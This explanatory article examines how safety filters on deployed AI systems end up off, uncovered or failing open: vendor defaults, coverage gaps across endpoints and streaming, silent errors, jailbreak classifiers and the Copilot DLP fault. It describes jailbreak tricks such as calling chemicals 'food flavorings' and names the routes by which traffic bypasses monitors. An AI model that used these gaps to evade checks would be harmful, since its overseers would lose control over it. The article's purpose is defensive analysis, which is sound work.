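# Default-off safety features and the fail-open problem in deployed AI systems

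## What a safety check is, and the ways it can be missing

A safety check is any software component outside a language model that examines the model's inputs, outputs or actions for harm. The model takes actions when it works as an agent, using software tools to send email or run code, for example. Companies that build products on a language model usually add such checks rather than rely on the model alone to keep harmful material out. A check that can block or change content is a filter, and one that only records or reports is a monitor. Many filters are classifiers, which score a text for how likely it is to belong to a category such as harassment or hate speech.

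A safety check produces no blocks or alerts if it is off, has crashed, or was never connected, but also if it is working and all the traffic is harmless. An operator (the team running the product) that sees no alerts could be in any of these situations, and each needs a different response.

### The path of a request

In an imaginary homework-help service, a pupil types a question. The application, which is the developer's own code, adds instructions and sends both as a prompt. An input filter reads the prompt, the model writes an answer, an output filter reads the answer, and the application displays it. Along the way, the components write entries to a log. Some of those entries become alerts, which a person is supposed to read.

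Commercial services follow this plan fairly closely. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that works alongside the models in Azure OpenAI and runs both the prompt and the completion (the model's answer) through a set of classifiers. *Understand and configure safety settings*, from Google's app development platform Firebase, describes how blocking works for Gemini, Google's family of models. If the filter blocks the prompt, the application gets no answer. If it blocks the answer, the service clears or redacts the text and gives safety as the reason for stopping.

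Agents need more checkpoints. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four: the user's input, the tool call (the action and data the agent proposes to send to a tool), the tool response (what comes back) and the final output. The two tool checkpoints are in preview and exist only for agents. They matter because a web page that an agent fetches can contain text that didn't come from the user, which a filter on the user's message never receives.

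A monitor has an effect only through the log and the person reading alerts. If it flags a request and nobody reads the flag, the result for the user is the same as with no monitor. The log and the reader are easy to leave off the diagram because they come at the end of the path and do not touch the request.

### What remains when a filter is off

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is text that the model writes, while a block is a decision that separate software makes about text. The two can look alike to a user, but a refusal usually reaches the application as an ordinary answer, so an operator who counts only blocks will miss it.

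Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes developers combining training before release, filters on inputs and outputs after release, and tracking tools. The article covers the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this combination "defence-in-depth", a security term, and describes its purpose as limiting the damage when an individual safeguard fails.

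"Filter off" therefore does not mean "no safety at all". In Gemini's case Firebase separates built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, which a developer cannot disable, from configurable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. A developer who turns off all four configurable filters still has the built-in protections, along with fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and for sensitive personal data. (Firebase does not break down how much of the built-in protection is training and how much is outside software.)

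With the classifier off, the developer loses a second check on the model's answers. A prompt crafted to get around the model's training may produce an answer that a separate classifier would recognise as harmful, but without that classifier, an attacker only has to get past the model. A category set to "off" also returns no safety rating, so the developer loses that measurement.

### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

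A verdict is the result, "found" or "nothing found", of a safety check that ran to completion. It can be a false positive, which flags harmless content, or a false negative, which passes harmful content. Adjusting a filter to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other; *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that catching more real attacks often means marking more legitimate inputs as malicious too. The meaning of "nothing found" also depends on the filter's setting. Gemini's filters rate content as negligible, low, medium or high, and the least restrictive active setting blocks only high, so content rated medium goes through.

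Suppose, with invented figures, that the homework service gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, and passes the other 989,060. Of those it passes, 50 are harmful, or about one in 20,000. Among requests that no filter examined, the rate is still one in 1,000. A verdict of "nothing found" is therefore evidence, though imperfect, that a request is harmless, and a missing verdict provides no such evidence.

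A verdict can be missing because of how someone set up the product. A safety check is default-off if the vendor ships it inactive, so that someone has to turn it on. It is unconfigured if it is available but nobody has set it up for the traffic in question, though the team may believe it is active. The term "off by default" can mislead readers who know it from computer security, where it is usually praise. *SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024) reviewed 148 papers on safe and secure defaults and found wide support for shipping functions such as network communication switched off, since each one may give an attacker a way in. The same literature recommends shipping security features switched on. One study in the review found that participants were happy with two-factor login when it was part of registration, but would not have taken the steps to add it later.

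A verdict can also be missing because something broke. A system fails open if it lets the request proceed when the safety check cannot give an answer, and fails closed if it stops the request. Electric door locks differ in the same way during a power cut. According to iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022), a "fail safe" lock unlocks when the power goes, which is failing open, and a "fail secure" lock stays locked, which is failing closed. On most such doors people inside can leave either way, so the choice is about who can get in.

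*CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines failing open more broadly, as responding to an error by falling back to a state that is less secure than other available options. MITRE says that designers typically do this to keep a product functioning and to limit administration and support costs, and that at the least it gives administrators a false sense of security.

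The term "fail safe" is best avoided for filters because it means failing open in the lock trade but usually means failing closed in computer security. Stopping is also not always the safe response to an error. Among the designs that Ruohonen reviewed, a robot stops moving, but drones open a parachute or fly home.

### Five states behind an empty result

An operator who finds nothing recorded against a request may be looking at any of the following.

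- Not enabled. Nobody turned the safety check on, or somebody turned it off.
- Enabled, but not applied to this request. The check is running, but the request took a route that the check does not cover. Microsoft, for instance, excludes from its content filtering the prompts and completions that audio models such as Whisper process. Coverage, the share of traffic that a check actually examined, can be well below 100% while the settings page shows the filter as on.
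- Started, but errored. The check received the request and then crashed, ran out of time or returned something the application could not read.
- Completed, with nothing found. This is the only state that gives any reason to think the content harmless, subject to false negatives.
- Found something, but the finding went nowhere. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, reproduced a case in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to applications. A pattern-matching detector returned a positive match, and the toolkit let the output through anyway, because no code connected the match to the decision to block.

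The error and the lost finding are often silent failures, meaning they raise no alarm and the system appears to work normally. Liao points out that they can happen without the software crashing or the check disappearing from the configuration. A check that is turned off is following its settings rather than failing, so better error handling will not reveal it.

Three of these states can look identical. Suppose the homework service stores a field called "flags" with every request, to hold the harm categories that the filter found. If no list comes back, the developer's code stores an empty one.

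| Request | What happened at the filter | Stored result |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil asks for help writing a threatening message to a classmate | The developer had turned the harassment category off, so no rating came back | flags: [ ] |
| A pupil pastes in a very long chat full of abuse | The filter timed out, and the application caught the error and carried on | flags: [ ] |
| A pupil asks how photosynthesis works | The filter read the question and found nothing | flags: [ ] |

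Only the photosynthesis question received a verdict, but a weekly count of clean requests would include all three. The application could have distinguished a missing rating, a timeout and a completed check, but it wrote the same value to the field for each.

If the filter misses a random tenth of the million requests for one of these reasons, the number of harmful requests with an empty field rises from 50 to 145, including 100 that the filter never checked. The number of flagged requests falls from 10,940 to 9,846. The person reading the alerts sees about 10% fewer than usual and could mistake this for good news. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working agent system, states that where most failures are silent, "an unvalidated guard is indistinguishable from a vacuous one".

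### Fail-safe defaults

The most directly relevant design rule is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access at the start, and the system identifies the conditions under which to grant it. The rule is one of eight principles for computers that hold information for several users in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which credits it to E. Glaser in 1965.

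They give two main reasons. First, the designers of any large system will think too little about some of the objects they are protecting, and under this rule whatever they overlooked stays inaccessible. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse people who should have access, and someone quickly detects it, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let the wrong person in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The homework service works by exclusion, since it stops a request only when a flag is present, so its mistakes stay hidden. It also breaks another of the eight principles, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object.

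The rule also works well for missing verdicts. A developer can write the application so that it releases an answer only after receiving a completed verdict of "nothing found". A filter that is off, bypassed or broken then stops the service, and users complain within minutes. But this means that any filter outage also takes down the product, which can be unacceptable. Ruohonen cites work on healthcare in which staff must sometimes get round access controls to save a patient's life. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves thought their principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules. Requiring proof that the check ran would also not have been enough in the NeMo case, where the detector did run, because the application must also act on what the verdict contains.

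The rule is hard to apply to the verdict itself, because nobody can list in advance every acceptable question a pupil might ask. Ruohonen observes that web browsers have the same problem. They rely on a list of dangerous sites, which violates the 1975 principle, because no one could maintain a list of the billions of legitimate ones. A harm classifier also works by exclusion. It scores content for reasons to refuse and passes whatever it does not recognise, so its false negatives tend to go unnoticed.

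One partial remedy is to refuse when the check is uncertain. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* applies fail-safe defaults to machine learning by having a system withhold low-confidence predictions, but gives good reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Attackers can adapt to the threshold or alter an input to raise the confidence. High confidence also suggests only that the model assigns no other label a high probability, not that its training data was relevant to the input. A new kind of harmful request could therefore be confidently classified as harmless. The paper favours measuring how well the training data supports a prediction, by comparing the input with the most similar training examples. Any such defence still involves a trade-off between catching more attacks and refusing fewer legitimate inputs.

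Wrong refusals are also a weaker sign of a fault in a classifier than they were in the file-access controls of 1975. A clerk locked out of a file she is entitled to read knows that something is broken. The imaginary filter wrongly flags 9,990 harmless requests on a normal day, so a fault that added a few hundred more might go unnoticed.

Agents' actions fall somewhere in between. A scheduling assistant may need only a calendar and an address book, and a developer can list those two tools and refuse every other call, much as Saltzer and Schroeder would have advised. But the wording of the invitations it sends is as open-ended as any other text, so the developer has to use a classifier to check it.

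## Why some vendors ship safety filters switched off

Google now supplies its Gemini models with the configurable filters off, although in 2024 it supplied them on. Microsoft and Slack still leave most of their filters on and accept that these will block some harmless requests. Vendors commonly leave a filter off because it wrongly refuses requests, slows responses, or adds computing costs, or because customers have their own rules.

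### How Gemini's default changed

In July 2024, Google's documentation listed "Block some" as Gemini's default safety setting in all four categories. This setting blocked any prompt or answer that the filter rated as having a medium or high probability of being unsafe. By November 2025, Google listed "Block none" as the default for newer stable models and "Block some" for the rest. By October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* listed the default as "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later models. "Block none" and "Off" both let everything in a category through, but under "Block none" the filter still rates the content and returns the ratings.

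Because the default depends on the model, a developer can lose the filter without changing a safety setting. Suppose the homework service launched in July 2024 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with no thresholds in its code. The filter would have blocked content rated medium or high. If the developer later switched the code to a 2.5 model, the configurable filters would have stopped blocking anything. The developer would have seen no error, because the software was working as designed.

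Google gives one reason for the current setting: "Due to the model's inherent safety, additional filters are Off by default." It adds that the model's default behaviour covers most uses, so developers should adjust the settings only if their application consistently requires it. In 2024, when the filters were on by default, it gave almost the same advice and described blocking at medium as a baseline "designed to work for most use cases". The models may have improved enough to justify the change, but Google cites no test results for either claim. *Safety and content filters*, Google's July 2026 documentation for cloud customers, also warns that the company's models can still generate harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly prompts them to.

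The change did not affect the built-in protections, which no developer can turn off. But Google's filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, is also off by default. This is harder to justify with the stated reason, because jailbreaks are meant to defeat the "inherent safety" that is supposed to make the filter unnecessary.

A developer who looks up the default may also find two conflicting answers. The July 2026 cloud documentation gives OFF as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and subsequent models. Further down, in the instructions for sending a test request, Google suggests using that same model but labels the medium threshold "(default)". Similarly, the November 2025 documentation gave "Block none" as the default for newer models but kept the old sentence about blocking medium and above by default. The references to the medium threshold are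 probably left over from earlier versions, but a team that read only those would believe it had an active filter when it had none.

Turning the filter on also takes care. For most developers, Gemini's filters act on the probability that content is unsafe and ignore how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. Cloud customers who set the filter in code get a method that uses both probability and severity by default, while those who set it in the web console get probability alone. The same threshold can therefore block different content depending on where the customer sets it.

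### Other vendors' defaults

Mistral, a French model developer, also leaves the choice to its customers. Mistral's *Safe Prompt* describes an option called safe_prompt, which begins the conversation with a short instruction to help with care and respect and to avoid harmful content. Mistral lists the default as false. The option is not strictly a safety check, because no separate component examines anything and the model may not follow the instruction.

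Mistral has now deprecated safe_prompt and recommends a feature called Custom Guardrails. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains that this feature sends the user's input to a separate moderation model before the main model receives it. This makes it a filter in the full sense, though it does not examine the main model's answers. Like safe_prompt, Custom Guardrails is opt-in, and the developer has to declare the guardrail in each request or attach it to an agent.

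Microsoft turns content filters on by default for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, in December 2025 the default filter blocked violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or above, in both prompts and answers. Any customer could make the filter stricter or more lenient, but customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn it off or have it label content without blocking it. Only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers at the time.

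Microsoft ships some safety filters switched off. One looks for indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a document the model will read. Another checks whether the source material supports the model's answers. Both require the developer to embed and format the documents in a particular way, so Microsoft could not simply switch them on for every application. A third, still in preview, looks for personal information in answers.

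Slack, the workplace messaging service, gives administrators three levels for the filters on its AI features. "Default" is meant to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. "Maximum" is meant to also block attempts to profile particular employees, for instance by their performance. "None" removes these filters but keeps Slack's other protections, such as the one against phishing links. Slack expects some wrong refusals, and one reason it gives for changing the level is to stop the filters from blocking legitimate work, such as asking policy questions or searching for security information.

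Cohere, another model developer, also has a protective default. Cohere's *Safety modes* describes the default setting, "CONTEXTUAL", which rejects harmful or illegal suggestions but otherwise puts few limits on the answer, and a "STRICT" setting, which avoids sensitive topics altogether. Requests that include tools or documents always use CONTEXTUAL, whatever the developer specified, so adding a tool to a STRICT request switches it to the looser mode.

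Default-on filters draw complaints. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a voice assistant that answers patients' questions about vaccination from official sources. It could answer "Are vaccines safe?" and "Do they contain poisons?" But when someone asked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?", Azure blocked the question before the model could reply, so the assistant couldn't answer the people who most needed it. A volunteer moderator suggested having the application rewrite the question in neutral clinical language before sending it to Azure, which would give the developer one more component to maintain.

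In an earlier complaint, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, Pierre-Yves (2025) reported that he had instructed a chatbot to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or the informal French word for "you", and the filter labelled this as sexual content of medium severity. Another user replied that the filter flagged half of his material for violence when he was trying to summarise publications on wartime Sri Lanka. Posts like these show that false positives happen, but not how often, since customers whose filters work well have little reason to post.

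A staff moderator also mistakenly told Rota that nobody can fully turn off content filtering on Azure. Microsoft's documentation describes how approved customers can do so. The difference may not matter in practice to a new customer, but the mistake is another sign that a filter's settings are easy to get wrong.

### Rare harms and wrong refusals

Even an accurate filter produces many wrong refusals when harmful requests are rare. The homework service in the earlier example receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A slightly weaker filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests but still wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would block 900 harmful requests and, like the earlier filter, 9,990 harmless ones. Only 8.3% of its 10,890 blocks would be correct.

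The general formula, where *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, is:

share of blocks that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *b*. If half of the requests were harmful, 98.9% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. A vendor's test set may contain a far higher share of harmful items than real traffic does, so a filter can do well in testing and still annoy customers. Mistral reports that between 80% and 100% of its moderation model's flags are correct on its internal test set, depending on the category. Those figures could be lower for a homework service if harmful items are rarer in its traffic than in the test set.

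This arithmetic is also the best argument for Google's position. If the model itself refuses 95% of the 1,000 harmful requests, only 50 get a harmful answer. A filter that catches 90% of those prevents 45 harmful answers but still blocks 9,990 harmless requests, or 222 for every harmful answer prevented. If the model refused nothing on its own, that ratio would be 11. As models get better at refusing, a filter of fixed quality prevents fewer harmful answers but blocks just as many harmless requests.

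One weakness in this argument is that it gives every harmful answer the same weight. Preventing one rude remark may not justify making 222 pupils rephrase a question, but preventing detailed help with a weapon easily would. Google's settings are consistent with this, since its protections against child exploitation and dangerous weapons are fixed, while those against harassment are configurable.

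The argument also depends on the model refusing reliably, which it may not do when someone is trying to get around its training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this on attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It built filters called Constitutional Classifiers and trained them on artificial examples it generated from written rules about what to allow. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model without the filters and 4.4% against the same model with them. Those attempts were designed to defeat the training, so the 86% applies to determined attackers and not ordinary users. The test also used a different company's model and a kind of harm that Google's fixed protections cover. The result is still a reason to doubt that safety training can replace a filter when users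 are hostile.

### Computing cost and delay

The first version of those classifiers required 23.7% more computation and led to refusals in an additional 0.38% of conversations, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced them. The refusal figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, so it rests on about 19 of them. The paper describes these increases as moderate and the system as practically viable, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, states that they had limited the system's viability in deployment.

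The original system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers had found ways to exploit this separation, for example by having the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but the new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair.

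They then added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the expensive classifier. Because the screen does not refuse anything itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users. The screen, newer underlying models and other optimisations together cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

In the final design, the screen is a linear probe. While a language model writes, it produces large sets of intermediate numbers that it would normally discard. The probe takes a weighted sum of some of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the model has already done the hard part of the computation, the probe adds almost none. The finished system uses about one fortieth as much computation as the single compute-intensive classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the model's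 own computation.

Refusals also fell. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic without letting its decisions affect users (a shadow deployment), and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. The savings did not seem to weaken the system. In 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no single method that worked across the target questions (a universal jailbreak). These figures all come from Anthropic's tests of its own product.

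If the homework service's filter still caught 90% of harmful requests but had Anthropic's refusal rates, the results per million requests would be as follows.

| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Number per million requests | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the invented filter) | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.38% (the 2025 classifiers) | 3,796 | 19% |
| 0.05% (the 2026 classifiers) | 500 | 64% |

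These numbers are probably too optimistic for a general filter. Anthropic's classifiers look for requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, which may be easier to recognise than harassment or hate speech because those depend so much on who is talking to whom. The numbers are also too optimistic for a weapons filter, because requests for such help must be much rarer than one in 1,000. If only ten requests in a million were real attempts, and a filter caught nine of them but wrongly blocked 500 others, less than 2% of its blocks would be correct. The filter could still be worth running because those nine people were seeking help with weapons of mass destruction.

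A linear probe needs access to the model's internal activations. Companies that run their own models, such as Google and Anthropic, have that access, but a developer who adds a separate filter to somebody else's model usually doesn't and has to pay for a second model to read the text.

Google does not charge Gemini's customers for the filters, so cost gives them little reason to leave the filters off. Google pays for the computation, so cost may have influenced its choice of default, but Google does not give this as a reason.

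Delay is harder to judge because there are fewer figures. A filter that reads a complete answer before releasing it makes the user wait for the whole text. Microsoft offers a streaming mode that checks the answer as the model generates it, and says this reduces the delay but gives no number. Anthropic's newer classifiers also check the answer in batches while the model is writing. But with streaming, the user may already have read the first part of a harmful answer when the filter stops it.

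### Customers with their own rules

No single threshold suits everyone. Google gives the example of a developer writing video game dialogue, who may want to allow more content rated as dangerous. Slack cites internal policies and regional regulations as reasons that needs differ. A company may also have its own moderation system, and a second filter that blocks content independently would interfere with it. Firebase advises such developers to choose "Block none", so that they receive Gemini's ratings and can apply their own policy.

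These are good reasons to make a filter adjustable, but they don't settle what its default should be. A game studio that wants looser rules can set them in a few lines of code, whatever the default is. The default matters most for teams that never open the settings, and those teams are unlikely to have their own policy that the filter would interfere with.

The wish to accommodate different customers' policies does not explain the latest change, to "Off". "Block none", which Google listed as the default for its newer stable models in 2025, already left decisions to the customer, and it still gave developers ratings they could act on or at least count. "Off" gives customers less information without giving them more freedom.

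### The Tempe crash

Engineers working on self-driving cars have also turned off safety systems for reasons that seemed sound. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but Uber, with Volvo's help, had set the braking to shut off whenever Uber's system was driving.

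The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo and Uber told the board that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars operated on the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them at once.

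Uber had also restricted emergency braking in its own system, in this case because of false alarms. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. If the maximum braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Early news coverage did not distinguish between the two decisions. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, for example, reported that the automatic braking was disabled to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, a reason that fits Uber's own braking better than Volvo's.

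Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active, using 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the real crash. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the results probably somewhat overstate how well Volvo's system would have worked.

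The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than the disabled braking, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone. But it found that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy by deactivating Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available while its own system was driving, so the incompatibility could be resolved.

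Turning off a text filter, like disabling a car's automatic braking, means relying more on another safeguard, although the two systems are very different. Uber had real problems with false alarms and conflicting commands, but disabling the braking was tolerable only if the operator was paying attention. The NTSB found that Uber had not supervised its operators effectively or dealt with their tendency to become complacent. Likewise, a developer who leaves Gemini's filters off is relying more heavily on the model's own refusals, and would need to test how reliable those are in the application.

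### How strongly a default holds

Default settings would hardly matter if most developers reviewed them before launch, but research suggests that many people do not change defaults. That research mostly concerns consumers and citizens making choices about things like organ donation, pensions and car insurance. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, it found that a default shifts decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average, which means that people choosing between two options pick the preselected one about 27 percent more.

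The effect behind this average varies widely between studies. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) note that the meta-analysis had an I² of 98%, meaning that nearly all the variation between studies reflects real differences in the effect rather than chance. Many of the studies found no effect or a negative one. White and colleagues also report four new experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample. Defaults that favoured the desired behaviour had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had more time.

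It is unclear which of these findings applies to software developers. They have weeks to decide and documentation to read, which would suggest a weak effect. But participants in an experiment at least know that they are making a choice, while a developer who copies a short example from a tutorial, sees the model answer, and moves on may never learn that the filter exists, however much time is available. The two-factor login study that Ruohonen reviewed seems closer to this situation, since its participants would not have gone looking for the feature either.

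Nobody appears to have published figures on how many AI deployments change a filter's default, or how many customers use opt-in features such as Mistral's guardrails. Vendors could probably produce these figures easily. Google receives developers' Gemini safety settings with their requests, and Microsoft stores each customer's filter configuration, so both companies have the data to calculate how often customers change the default.

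## How requests end up outside a safety check that exists

After configuring a safety check, a team still has to connect it to the product's traffic. In many products these are separate steps, often done in different screens or files and sometimes by different people. If someone misses the second step, the check appears in the settings but never receives a request, and because nothing has crashed, there is no error to investigate.

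### Policies that apply to nothing

In Microsoft 365, an organisation can label a file "Highly Confidential", but the label may not keep Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from reading it. One way to block Copilot is a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a set of rules about where labelled material may go. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) tells administrators to check which usage rights the label grants and whether any DLP rule covers Copilot before they assure the legal department that Copilot cannot read its files. The label's name shows neither, so a file can carry the label even when no DLP rule for Copilot covers it.

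The employee who labels the file and the administrator who writes the rules may each assume the other has dealt with Copilot. A rule based on labels also doesn't protect a confidential file that nobody labelled.

The opposite mistake is an assignment that points to a missing policy. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that sits between an application and the companies whose models it uses. It can run safety checks on the traffic and, like several other vendors, calls them guardrails. An administrator can attach a guardrail to an API key, the credential that an application sends with its requests. According to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, version 1.111.0 and later reject a new assignment if no guardrail has that name, which suggests that earlier versions would have accepted a misspelt name. Even now, LiteLLM checks only the names that an edit adds. If someone deletes a guardrail, a key can keep the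 old name through later edits, and an administrator reviewing that key would see the name of a check that no longer exists.

### Checks that a request has to ask for

Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs models from several companies. Creating a guardrail in Bedrock does not apply it to anything. AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the developer specifies the guardrail in each request to the model, in the header or in a field called guardrailConfig, depending on the type of call. A developer can also associate a guardrail with an agent, which covers the prompts sent to that agent and its responses. If another part of the application calls the same model directly, the developer would need to specify a guardrail in those requests too.

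AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration* lists the guardrail's identifier as optional, and the permitted format includes an empty string. A program that failed to load the identifier from its settings could therefore send a blank one and pass the format check, though Bedrock might still reject it later. Even when a request includes a guardrail, some fields may go unchecked. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* notes that a guardrail specified this way does not evaluate every field when the model uses tools.

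Developers have to remember the guardrail in each place where an application calls the model. The homework service might also have a nightly job that writes progress reports for teachers and a feature that generates quiz questions, each written by a different person. If an application has 20 such places and each independently has a 95% chance of including the guardrail, the chance that all 20 are covered is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

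When LiteLLM's default_on setting is true, a guardrail runs on every request through the gateway, even if the request lists different guardrails or none. Otherwise, the guardrail runs only if the request names it or an administrator has attached it some other way, such as through an API key. The sample code in an older page, LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrails*, includes a comment that a check with default_on set to false is off for all requests by default.

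Developers often start from sample code, which can leave out the default_on setting. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* explains how to connect a detector from Lakera, a security company. Its sample configuration defines three guardrails, none of which has default_on. The sample test request names one of the three, and the page shows the error to expect when that guardrail blocks the request.

A developer who follows these instructions will see the guardrail block the test, because the test request names it, and may reasonably conclude that it works. But the developer's own application does not name a guardrail in its requests, so none of its traffic gets checked. The other two guardrails in the sample, one of which should log violations without blocking them, do not run even during the test.

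A team may have sensible reasons to make checks selective. It may want different checks for different customers, or may not want to pay to check text that its own staff wrote. But an application sends the same request whether its developer left a check off deliberately or forgot to turn it on.

### Models, categories and endpoints left out

Some checks cannot examine certain kinds of traffic, however the team configures them. Microsoft, for example, does not apply Azure's content filter to Whisper, which turns speech into text. If the homework service sends the transcript of a pupil's question to a chat model, the filter checks it as part of the prompt. But if the service displays the transcript directly, for instance as captions in an online lesson, the filter never examines it.

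A filter can also check a request for only some harms. On Azure, the classifiers for jailbreaks and for copyrighted text and code are optional. The detector for indirect attacks works only if the developer marks where each document begins and ends in the prompt. Without those markers, it doesn't work even when it is turned on in the settings.

Sample code can leave categories unset too. LiteLLM's example for Presidio, a tool that finds personal information, lists credit card numbers, email addresses and US social security numbers. A British service that copied the list would have no entry for National Insurance numbers.

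Language is a less clear-cut case. Microsoft trained and tested its four main harm classifiers on eight languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, and says they can work in many others, though the quality may vary. The classifiers still check a message in Turkish, which is not one of the eight, but a result of "nothing found" is weaker evidence that the message is harmless than it would be for one in English. Both results look the same in the log.

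Coverage can shrink when an application changes how it calls the model. An endpoint is an address at which a service accepts a particular type of request. OpenAI has an older endpoint for conversations, Chat Completions, and a newer one, Responses, and Anthropic has its own, called Messages. The coverage of the Lakera check differs among them when it runs through LiteLLM:

| Endpoint | Request text that the check examines | Does it examine the model's answer? |
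|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | The user's messages | Yes, if the answer is not streamed |
| Responses | The user's input | No |
| Anthropic Messages | The user's messages, but not the main system prompt | No |

A developer who moved from Chat Completions to Responses would keep the check on the user's text but lose the check on the answer. The input filter would still block some requests, so the team would have little reason to suspect a change. LiteLLM also reports a test in which text that should have triggered the check reached the model provider when it was placed only in the "instructions" field of a Responses request. The coverage that LiteLLM verified does not include messages between agents or tool calls through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to other software.

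LiteLLM published these gaps and the version on which it tested the request fields, so a careful developer can plan around them. A colleague's change is harder to anticipate. LiteLLM lets an administrator limit a guardrail to either streamed or non-streamed requests, and the other kind bypasses it. If a guardrail covers only non-streamed requests and the user interface team later turns on streaming to make answers appear sooner, all the traffic could bypass the guardrail without anyone having edited it.

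### The Copilot fault of early 2026

A vendor's mistake can also remove coverage that an administrator set up correctly. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails even though they were correctly labelled and customers had DLP policies in force telling Copilot to ignore them. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that allowed Copilot to pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The policies seem to have worked in other folders.

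Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and by 10 February it was rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by 24 February. The fault therefore lasted at least 20 days for some customers, and possibly much longer. Fox News dated it from late January, when customers reported it, but they may have taken some time to notice it. Office365ITPros asked whether the fault had always existed or came from a later software change. Fox News also reported that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected.

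The Office365ITPros writer specialises in this software, but he did not notice that his own organisation was on the affected list until a reader commented on his site. By then the fix had reached him, and the policy worked when he tested it. He sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. During the fault, users asking about their sent mail would have received an ordinary summary.

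According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they were not already authorised to see and that its data protection policies had remained in place. The claim about access is plausible, since people's sent messages and drafts are mostly their own writing. But the policies were meant to keep labelled messages out of Copilot altogether, whoever was asking, and they failed to do so even though they were still in the settings.

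Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items is also an obvious folder to test, because confidential messages routinely end up there. The customers had written a rule about a label, with no exception for any folder. Microsoft's software introduced an exception that an administrator could not have found by reviewing the rule.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI

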